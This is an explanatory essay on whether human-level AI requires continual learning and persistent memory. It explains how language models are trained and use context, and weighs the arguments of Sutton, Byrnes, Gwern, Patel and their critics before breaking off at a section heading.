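# Does human-level AI need continual learning and persistent memory?

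## How language models learn and remember, and what "needed" could mean

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience, without losing much of what was known before. People do it routinely at work. After six months in the job, an accounts clerk knows which suppliers send wrong invoices and how the manager likes a report laid out, and has a feel for odd-looking figures that would be hard to write down. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, does not normally change in this way. After six months of the same work, it starts each session as it was on the first day, apart from a file of notes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is typical. According to Anthropic's documentation, every session "begins with a fresh context window", and two kinds of file carry knowledge over from earlier sessions. The user writes one kind, as standing instructions,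 and Claude writes the other, from earlier corrections and preferences. The software loads both at the start of a session, and the model takes them into account like any other text, with no guarantee that it will follow them.

Researchers disagree about whether human-level AI needs continual learning and persistent memory. Human-level AI roughly means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can, but researchers also disagree about whether that includes learning a new job. Much of the disagreement depends on where a model stores its knowledge and how long that knowledge lasts, so this section first explains how models learn and remember.

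### Training and the frozen model

A neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which start out random. A language model reads text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and for each position in a text it produces a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really does come next. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the error, called the loss, is

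$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to what actually followed.

Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. After enough of these steps on enough text, the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of skill. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and also train it on people's ratings of its answers.

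Once developers release a model, its weights stay fixed while people use it, and such a model is called frozen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, points out that a user's praise for an answer in a chat does not change the weights. It adds that this offers some protection, because hostile users could easily train a model to be racist if every piece of feedback changed it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual arrangement as a strict separation, in which a model is either learning or talking to users, never both at once.

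### Context and notes

A frozen model can still respond to new information because its output depends on its context window, the text it can take into account at once, as well as on its weights. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, had room for about two million tokens, which the news site Transformer equates to some 25 novels.

The part of the network that lets one token draw on earlier ones is called attention. For every token, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each token so far, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values $v_i$ in those shares:

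$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. A token whose key matches the query well contributes a lot, and one whose key matches badly contributes almost nothing. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them and does not compute them again for each new word. This store is the KV cache. It works as the model's short-term memory, it takes up more room with every token, and it belongs to the session.

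Attention lets a model get better at a task from material in its context window, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Suppose a user pastes in ten customer complaints, each with a made-up category code, and then an eleventh without one. A capable model will often supply the right code, even though the scheme wasn't in its training data. OpenAI first demonstrated this kind of learning with GPT-3 in 2020. The ten examples change only the keys and values that later tokens draw on, so the skill is lost in a new session that doesn't include them.

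External memory is the usual remedy. The system writes notes, files or database entries, and later reads some of them back into the context window. In a common form, retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context. Transformer compares such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his own skin. These systems can fail in several places. *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026) explains that when a chatbot seems to have forgotten something, the detail may still be in the context but get too little attention, or the application may never have fetched it.

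Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, argues that human memory works differently from a frozen model's. He writes that in a person "The model is the memory", meaning that the brain's connections never stop changing and the only separate system for recording things is external, such as sticky notes and alarm clocks. The contrast with a frozen model is fair, but the claim about the brain is too simple, because people seem to have at least two memory systems inside it. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex learns slowly, in a way more like the training of a neural network.

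### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), sort continual learning by where the change happens. In-context learning builds up over the turns of one session and is lost when the session ends. In storage-based learning, the system writes to an external store that it can read in later sessions, but its weights don't change; ChatGPT's memory and an agent's saved "skills" are examples. In parameter-based learning, experience after release changes the system's parameters, usually its weights.

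They formalize this by letting $z_{s,t}$ be the internal state of the system after turn $t$ of session $s$, including its context, stored notes and weights. The system's answer to an input $x$ comes from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. If $z$ never changes, the same question has the same distribution of answers on any day and for any user. Learning at any level changes $z$, so two copies of one model can diverge after working for different people.

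In this report, a frozen model has fixed weights but may still learn through its context or notes, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system frozen only if it has none of the three mechanisms. Their boundary also excludes one-off fine-tuning by a user and the release of a new version. A company can steadily improve its product by replacing its model every few months, even if none of those models learns from use. In practice, one system can combine all the levels, and changes to its store or weights can apply to one user or to everyone.

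Under another working definition, from research on the safety of AI agents, a system needs only to undergo persistent updates during deployment to count as a continual learner. This is close to a yes-or-no test, and a coding agent that adds a line to its notes after a mistake already passes it. Systems that pass can still differ in how well they learn: how often they update, how efficiently they pick up useful knowledge and skills, and how well they keep their older abilities. Persistence also comes in degrees. A context that lasted through a project of several months would be enough for that project, even if someone erased it at the end.

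The requirement that old abilities survive addresses catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that improves one ability can damage another. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large ones. When a session ends, a model returns to its earlier state and keeps everything it had at release, whereas a bad weight update can destroy abilities the developers paid for. Mixing old material in with the new reduces the damage. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a much-praised recent method from Google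 probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

### Three senses of "needed"

The claim that human-level AI needs continual learning can mean three things, and people who make it do not always specify which.

The claim that human-level AI needs continual learning can be a claim about what "human-level" means. On this reading, a system that cannot learn in a lasting way is not at human level, however well it performs, just as someone who cannot read music is not a sight-reader. No experiment could refute this definition, so we can only ask whether it is useful.

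The claim that human-level AI needs continual learning and persistent memory can be a practical one. On this reading, human-level AI is defined by how well it performs, and no frozen model will ever perform that well. Henning, in *Continual Learning*, gives the example of a household robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. Evidence bears directly on this version of the claim. If a frozen model with good notes did a skilled job for a year as well as a person does, the claim would be false, at least for that job.

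"Needed" can also be a claim about speed and cost. Frozen models might eventually reach human level with more training data and more frequent releases, but systems that learn from their own work might reach it sooner or more cheaply. Someone who believes only this should answer "no" when asked whether human-level AI needs continual learning, but may still spend all their research money on continual learning.

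Each of these also leaves open which level of learning is meant. In September 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "AI that learns continuously" and added that current language models do not. Reece (2026), a software developer, accepted the definition but disagreed about current models. He reported that his coding assistant had built up seven megabytes of small text files about his work, and that the effect was by now "almost indistinguishable from learning". They agree that AGI needs continuous learning but disagree about whether notes can provide it.

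### A definition that counts memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to make lasting memory part of what AGI means. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a long-established theory of human intelligence. The abilities range from general knowledge and mathematics to hearing and speed, and each is worth 10% of a total score.

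Long-term memory storage is one of the ten. Four of its points are for linking things, such as a face with a name or a procedure with its label, three are for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three are for exact recall. To separate storage from short-term memory, the tests take place in a new session, with external tools turned off, after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience. In one test, the system learns an arbitrary cipher under a made-up name and must later encrypt a message with it. In another, it reads a new 3,000-word story and later answers questions about the plot and the characters' motives.

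GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero on storage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to be misled because a long context window or a searchable database can hide this gap. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts require a lot of computation and cannot support work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

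The scoring scheme suits its purpose rather badly, because if each ability counts for a tenth, a system with no lasting memory can still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, say that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and advise readers to look at the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with averages that do not let strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. With a geometric mean, for instance, a single zero brings the whole score to zero or close to it.

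A bigger difficulty is that the zero makes sense for the model but looks harsh for the product people were using. From April 2025, some months before Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores, ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Several of their sample tests, such as recalling last week's discussion or signing off emails in the way the user prefers, cover the kind of task that feature is meant for. Their rules exclude external tools, with internet search as the example, but leave unclear whether a product's own memory counts as one.

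Much has changed since, but in August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. External memory has improved. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system, introduced in June 2026, that keeps combining and refreshing what ChatGPT has stored about a user, so that a conversation starts "from shared context rather than from scratch". Learning within a session has improved far more. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that item to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places AI agents in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Every leading model scored under 1% when the benchmark launched, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the later model of that name scored 99.9%.

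A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of learning on the spot, but it doesn't change the zero for storage, because the storage tests take place in a new session. The dispute over how to define AGI has continued. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Within hours, Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

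Other definitions give memory less prominence. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, uses one that requires a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and self-evaluation, but awards no separate points for memory storage. So a definition alone cannot show that continual learning is necessary, and most people who call it necessary also mean that it is needed in practice. For example, Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, judge that lasting memory needs a breakthrough, perhaps one on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, while ordinary engineering can probably close every other gap revealed by the ten-part definition, which Khoja helped write.

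### Four positions

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed hold that human-level AI must keep changing its own weights. They argue in the Sequoia Capital interview that the world is far too complex for any fixed model of it to stay accurate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others argue that AI workers must learn on the job, by whatever mechanism, because that is a large part of what makes human workers valuable. A third group thinks that broad training, long context and written notes are enough, or nearly enough. One of them, the researcher Nathan Lambert, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. A fourth position, inspired by the brain and by people with amnesia, is that a capable system needs both a fast memory for particular events and a slow one that gradually absorbs what is worth keeping.

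## The case that human-level AI must keep changing its own weights

### Sutton: learning from one's own experience

Sutton's position rests on a view of intelligence much older than language models, which he set out at length in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel. In this view, an agent, whether animal or machine, experiences an endless stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and intelligence is the ability to change those actions to increase the rewards. The agent's knowledge consists of predictions about this stream, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action. It can check these predictions against what happens next, so it can keep learning for as long as it runs. Sutton therefore finds the term "continual learning" odd, and he told Sequoia Capital that nobody would have needed the adjective before the current excitement about AI.

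Temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton invented, is how such an agent can learn from a goal that is still far off. The agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of all the reward still to come from its present situation $s$. When it moves to a new situation $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, it compares the new estimate with the old one and corrects the old one:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta,$$

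where $\gamma$, usually just below one, makes distant rewards count for less and $\alpha$ is a small step size. A chess program that captures a piece now expects to win, so $\delta$ is positive and the program reinforces the capture at once, long before the game ends. Sutton thinks that someone who spends ten years building a company learns from signs of progress in much the same way. In a large network $V$ depends on the weights, and every correction of this kind changes them.

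In Sutton's view, a language model has nothing to check its output against. Its training text records what people wrote in various situations, and it learns to write similar text. When it later talks to a user, no reply counts as the right one, and a surprising response from the user does not change the model. Patel objected that models do change course within a context, since one that is stuck on a mathematics problem will often notice, drop its approach and start again. Sutton did not accept this as learning. He is right that the weights stay the same, but later evidence counts against his claim as a description of behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to explain if a model with fixed weights makes no use of what has just happened.

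Sutton's better argument is about the world's complexity, and he and Javed call it the big world hypothesis. The world includes other agents as complex as the learner, so a learner can at best form a rough approximation that fits the part of the world it is in, and it can't know in advance which part that will be. Sutton applied this to a new employee, who has to learn what their particular clients and colleagues like, not what people like on average. When Patel asked where that context would be kept, Sutton answered that in a continual learner "it just goes into the weights".

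The hypothesis gives a good reason to learn something after release, but much less reason to think that the learning must go into the weights, because an accounts clerk could write down a good deal about the suppliers. Javed gives an example where written notes would hardly be enough. Some people lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are, and at first they cannot walk at all. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains replace something that had been true for 20 years and that the whole skill of walking depended on. Javed grants that some of what an assistant learns can stay in its context. He also accepts pre-training, but objects to stopping there.

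Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point, with learning from experience added on top. Sutton conceded that this is possible in principle, but he objected on historical grounds. As he argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, researchers who build human knowledge into their systems tend to get attached to it, and then lose to methods that rely on computation and experience. This pattern in how researchers behave may not hold this time. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called imitation "just short horizon RL" (reinforcement learning), in which each training episode is one token long. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors along Sutton's lines. If he is right about the order, human-level AI does not need what Sutton describes, even if its successors do.

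### Byrnes: knowledge is more than information

Sutton mostly assumes that lasting knowledge belongs in the weights. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for this in 2026. He concluded that a model cannot acquire the ability to learn continually by imitating people or programs that have it. He does not claim that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open whether someone could build a good continual learner by wrapping a language model in code that keeps retraining it, but he says the learning would then come from the retraining.

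Byrnes bases his idea of real continual learning on programs such as DeepMind's deep Q network of 2013, which learned to play Atari games, and AlphaZero of 2017, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Both have one rule for choosing the next move and another for permanently adjusting the weights. They start from random weights, learn without copying experts, and get better the longer they run. He thinks the human brain also learns in broadly this way.

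According to Byrnes, such a learner gains knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about the world, as distinct from information about what is going on. Longer context windows and better notes help a model keep track of information, but he considers them a poor substitute for knowledge. His example is a 15-year-old who will become a world expert in some field by the age of 35. No set of scratchpads, however good, could give the 15-year-old what those 20 years will. Similarly, no text in the context window could turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into GPT-5.

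One critic thought this definition was arbitrary, arguing that a system is learning if it records new facts in a database, retrieves them and uses them. In time, the critic said, it might store the usable content of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database drawn from a thousand modern textbooks and asked to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Grog looks up a safety rule about pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what "laser", "pulse" or "nanosecond" means here, and every entry that might explain one of these words contains others he doesn't know. He would need years of study before he could use the database.

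The critic pointed out that a language model is nothing like Grog, because its training has already covered lasers. Byrnes agrees, but says that the model is in Grog's position for any science that does not exist yet, as a person of today would be on waking up in 2100. This answer seems good to me for new sciences but weak for most jobs. A clerk's work involves new facts about suppliers and invoices, but the concepts are old, and a frozen model can use a database that combines old concepts in new ways. Byrnes himself thinks that a person who had read a language model's worth of code could do a typical eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. If much skilled work is like that, his argument doesn't rule out frozen models doing much of it.

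### A century in a sealed datacenter

The new concepts also have to build on one another. Byrnes imagines completely sealing off a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase for powerful AI, and giving its inhabitants a virtual world to live in for the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, each built on ideas that were themselves new a few decades before. Byrnes is sure that language models with fixed weights and very long contexts would not, whereas Amodei has suggested that longer context might be enough. Byrnes expects no such difference over a single minute, because a person can't develop much of a new concept in that time either.

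Learning needs an environment. Some readers raised this as an objection, noting that people need data as well and that babies shut in a box for a century would not even learn to talk. But the inhabitants of this datacenter start as educated adults and have a world to experiment in, and their need for an environment doesn't determine whether what they learn can stay in the context window.

A more troublesome objection is that developers could copy the weights of a continual learner after it had acquired deep understanding over the years. Even if the copy never learned again, it would understand just as much as the original did that day. So if a frozen model lacks real understanding today, the cause may be how it learned rather than the freezing. Sutton expects people to copy trained robots in this way, though he would let each copy go on learning. Byrnes has not answered this objection directly,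 but his examples suggest a reply. A copy of AlphaZero frozen after a million games plays as well as the original did at that point but will never improve, and a frozen genius who has founded one new science will never found a second. This would support his claim about the sealed century, but I think the objection stands if human-level AI only has to match people's present abilities.

People also don't have to keep using the same snapshot, since each new release can draw on what developers learned from the last. Humans run that process now, and a sealed datacenter would have no human developers, though AI systems might take over their work. Byrnes doubts that language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights without outside help, but when pressed he declined to argue the point and said that time would tell.

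### What a frozen transformer can imitate

The most technical part of Byrnes's argument concerns a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, trained to imitate a deep Q network that is learning to play the Atari game Breakout. The Q network starts with random weights and improves over a million iterations, while the transformer trains on predicting its next move. The experimenters then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by predicting one move after another. Byrnes asks whether the transformer would keep improving for another ten million moves, as the Q network would, until it did things that the Q network had never done during the transformer's training.

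Byrnes says no. The teacher, with weights $w_t$ at step $t$, chooses the action $a$ with the highest estimated value $Q(s_t, a; w_t)$, and after each move it updates roughly as follows:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_w Q(s_t, a_t; w_t),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the same kind of error as in Sutton's method. The frozen transformer has to predict $a_t$ from the history of the game with its own weights $\theta$ fixed:

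$$p_\theta(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_t).$$

To keep imitating the teacher in unfamiliar areas, the imitator would have to work out from that history what millions of updates had done to $w$, or find something equivalent, using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. Byrnes believes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out. Doing that means running the learning algorithm itself, which makes the imitation unnecessary.

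Some researchers think that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, which would seem to give it no limit of this kind. In Bayesian inference a learner has a range of hypotheses $h$ and shifts its belief towards those that fit the data $D$:

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Byrnes argues that enough data will lead a learner to the truth only if the truth is among its hypotheses, because evidence cannot raise $P(h)$ from zero. He accepts that an ideal learner would imitate the deep Q network perfectly. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable hypothesis, would find the network's learning rule, but no possible computer could run it. A transformer can consider only what its own layers can compute, and he thinks a large learning algorithm running for millions of steps is far beyond that.

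Nobody has proved that a network with fixed weights can't reproduce a learning process. A very large network might be able to represent the learning of a much smaller one, and one critic said that ten years ago the same reasoning would have seemed to rule out AI that does eight hours of a programmer's work. The argument also depends on the architecture. A network that carries a billion changing numbers from step to step could in principle use them as a second set of weights. Byrnes accepts this, but expects that no one could train such a network to do it or afford to run it. He is also unpersuaded by experiments in which transformers appear to have copied a learning process, because he suspects that they copied only the strategies that process had found. His position is a judgement about cost and difficulty, and it could be wrong.

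### The textbook of an unknown science

Byrnes's last thought experiment is the easiest to test. A model is given a textbook of a wholly new science in its context window and asked to criticise and extend the science. For example, he proposes training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

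Byrnes's reason is that each layer can build only on the layers below it, so in one pass a network with $L$ layers can take at most about $L$ steps that depend on one another. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them, and he thinks a whole field of such ideas needs far more steps than the layers allow. A person gets around this limit by learning along the way, so after a few weeks the early chapters are familiar and the later ones begin to make sense. A frozen model's weights stay the same however many times it reads the book.

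Reasoning models, however, write out their thoughts, and each token goes back in at the bottom layer. After $T$ tokens, the longest possible chain of steps is closer to $L \times T$. A model might write an explanation of matrices suited to what it already knows, and the stored keys and values for that explanation could then serve later tokens much as changed weights would. Byrnes replies that notes in the context window are just more textbook material, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. His opponent in this exchange agreed that current models were bad at this, but thought that reinforcement learning on long tasks could teach them to write better explanations for themselves and to notice when one had failed. He added that automating AI research might not require a whole new field's worth of concepts.

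I don't think Byrnes or his critics can settle this by argument, because it depends on whether good enough explanations exist and whether models can find them. *Introducing talkie* (2026) reports something close to the experiment. Its language model learned only from English text written before 1931. The researchers gave such "vintage" models a Python programming test, with randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples, and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but they improved steadily with size. In one success, a vintage model was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing the plus five to a minus five. The model did use a notation that did not exist in 1930, but it made only a very small change to a worked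 example, and letter-shifting ciphers are ancient. The result fits Byrnes's prediction for models of that size, while the improvement with scale gives his critics some hope.

Results in mathematics have weakened Byrnes's claim that language models, for all their achievements, were not producing useful new conceptual frames. Some of the models' successes do fit his description. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026) describes a ChatGPT proof that used a formula well known in neighbouring areas, which no one had thought to apply to this kind of question. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who then tidied up the proof, said it had led to a new way of thinking about large numbers, but that its long-term significance was uncertain. A result about prime numbers from an unreleased version of Claude went further. According to Scientific American's *No,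 AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* (August 2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one. The headline referred to the Riemann hypothesis, which AI had also helped to prove by November. If the models' weights stayed fixed while they worked, then frozen models can have new ideas. Byrnes's case now rests mainly on the harder test of whether they can build further layers of ideas on top of those, as people do over a career.

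### Gwern: people who fail, retry and succeed

The independent writer Gwern Branwen, usually known as Gwern, came to a similar view in 2025 from data on how long a task AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had timed people on a range of mostly software tasks and then tried AI agents on the same ones. The agents did well on short tasks, and their success fell off steeply as the tasks got longer. Gwern thought this was what one should expect of a system that doesn't learn while it works. If each of $n$ essential steps fails with the same probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of finishing is

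$$P = (1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

A system that makes an error on 1% of steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

People seemed to Gwern to work differently. Someone who can't do a job in four hours may well have done it after 48. They fail at a step, try again, and after enough repetitions get it right almost every time, even if they did other things for days in between. In the formula, $\varepsilon$ falls as the work goes on. If it starts at 1% and halves every 50 steps, the chance of finishing never drops below about 48%, however long the task. Gwern attributed the difference to frozen weights, and predicted that if models could fine-tune themselves on the job, their success rate would fall more slowly as tasks got longer, closer to the human pattern. He also asked why anyone still fine-tuned models instead of putting the data in the context,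 if attention over a long context were a perfect substitute for training.

That last question shows that the two are not equivalent in practice, at least not with the same resources. The rest of the argument is less secure, because nothing in the formula depends on where the learning takes place. An agent that stops repeating a mistake because the mistake is still in its context also lowers its $\varepsilon$. METR had already seen some of this. Repeating an unsuccessful action caused OpenAI's o1 to fail about a sixth as often as it caused an earlier version of GPT-4 to fail. Another critic of Gwern's view thought that models simply needed to learn better, generalising well from few examples, and that this had little to do with learning continually.

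People also do worse on long tasks than Gwern assumed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits the same kind of curve to METR's human participants as to the models, and finds that people's success also falls with task length, to about 22% for 16-hour tasks. Longer tasks in the set also tend to be harder, so length alone does not explain the fall. GPT-5 was more reliable than these people on tasks of up to about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones. Claude Opus 4.5's success fell with length at roughly the same rate as theirs. If frozen weights made the models' curve so steep, a newer model with frozen weights should not have flattened it this much. However, METR plays down its human figures because the participants had little incentive to finish the long tasks, and an employee whose job depended on the result would probably have kept trying.

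## The case that AI workers must learn on the job

Patel became interested in continual learning through his experience as an employer rather than through a theory of intelligence. By June 2025 he had spent, by his own estimate, more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast business. Patel (2025) asked models to rewrite automatic transcripts as a person would, find clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. These tasks should suit a language model because they are short, self-contained, and have text as both input and output, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors, meanwhile, had become extremely good, mostly by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked.

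Patel therefore argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and keep finding small improvements, and less because they are clever. A model may start out better than an average person, but it does not improve from there. The user can reword its instructions, but in his experience this produced nothing like an employee's progress. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect data on each white-collar task and automate such work within five years. Patel thought that if progress stalled, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Models would do many of the subtasks tolerably well, but firms would still hire people.

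### The saxophone and the saved paragraphs

Patel's best-known illustration is a music lesson. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never touched a saxophone and must now play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn to play from the notes, however good they became. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel used the same story to argue that AI cannot do whole jobs as well as people if it can pass only text files from one session to the next.

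The comparison is unfair to models in one respect, because the pupils have never played the saxophone, whereas a language model has practised most kinds of writing before anyone gives it written instructions. A professional saxophonist could read a page about what a particular band likes and use it the same evening. Written instructions are useless for teaching a model a skill that training left out, but they can do a lot to adjust one it already has.

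Patel's difficulty with essays seems to be that the model has to adjust to his style in every session. All its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs, which he rewrote himself and showed to the model. Its suggestions then became good, so it could evidently work in his style once it had seen enough of it, but the next session started without those paragraphs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, called this a "Skill Issue", meaning that the user could fix it. If a few paragraphs are enough, Patel could save some and load them at the start of every session. Mowshowitz seems to be right about this example, and his remedy doesn't change the model's weights.

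Patel had a harder case from programming. When a session in Claude Code grows too long, the software replaces the conversation with a summary. Claude would then often undo an optimization it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for it. The same thing had happened to Mowshowitz. He suggested putting a comment next to the code to explain why it should stay, as programmers do for one another, though he did not know whether this worked yet. Models have since become better at using notes, but they are still unreliable at it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, that kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. But Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reports that Claude's memory system also leads it to end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

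Mowshowitz also thought that Patel was comparing trained people with an untrained tool. An American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and about four more of residency, and in many jobs new employees spend years costing more than they bring in. A company that put comparable effort into one AI worker could fine-tune it, build tools for it and have it pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor. This might work even for the saxophone, since Mowshowitz was confident he could eventually write a program that made a robot play one essentially perfectly. That is a fair point about external memory, because a program can store a skill in a form that no reader has to interpret, but it would be much harder to write a program that captures what Patel's audience enjoys.

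Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that simple fine-tuning and a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems. He thought people at work mostly learn by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that a model could learn the same way through reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considered both differences of degree.

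All these remedies need somebody to choose the examples, write the comments or run the training, whereas Patel's editors did the equivalent for themselves. Mowshowitz makes a good case that users can recover much of the lost value, but Patel's next essay is about the effort this takes for each task.

### Training skills in one at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel inferred from AI companies' spending that they did not expect models to learn on the job as people do any time soon. A whole industry was selling them practice environments in which a model learns, by reward, to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might need, and Patel argued that this preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn the same way.

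In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimated that preparing to train a model takes hundreds of human experts or more for each skill, who write examples and scoring guides. Some of the advertised jobs are for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files. In training, the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now heads Safe Superintelligence, has also said that reinforcement learning yields "a relatively small amount of learning" for the computation it takes, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*.

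However, the spending is ambiguous evidence of what companies believe. A company that expected to have AI that learns like a human in three years would still want to sell spreadsheet skills until then. It is also cheaper to teach a skill once, for every customer, than to have each customer's copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he argues that people underestimate how much of a job consists of skills specific to one company.

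Patel illustrates this with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that her work had lately involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute that, but he argues that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a person can learn each task from a few comments.

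Some skills may be impossible to train in advance at any price. Patel observed in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that training by reward works best where the model can attempt the same task many times. A thousand copies of an agent can each work on a programming task in an identical copy of the software. Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies going through its checkout, although companies can build imitation websites for them to practise on. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to find out which move won it. An AI could get the relevant experience only by doing the work itself, and only in small amounts.

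Patel argues that current methods let a model learn quickly or lastingly, but not both. A model can learn a lot in context during one session, but the stored keys and values take up memory. He puts this at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an older open model, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens. He estimates that an hour of video uses about a million tokens, so an AI video editor that kept six months of footage in context would need an absurd amount of memory, even if newer designs used far less per token. Updating the weights takes no extra memory but requires far more examples. Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, does learn from use, but it draws on more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective, and no single office produces that much data.

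### A fast learner instead of a finished expert

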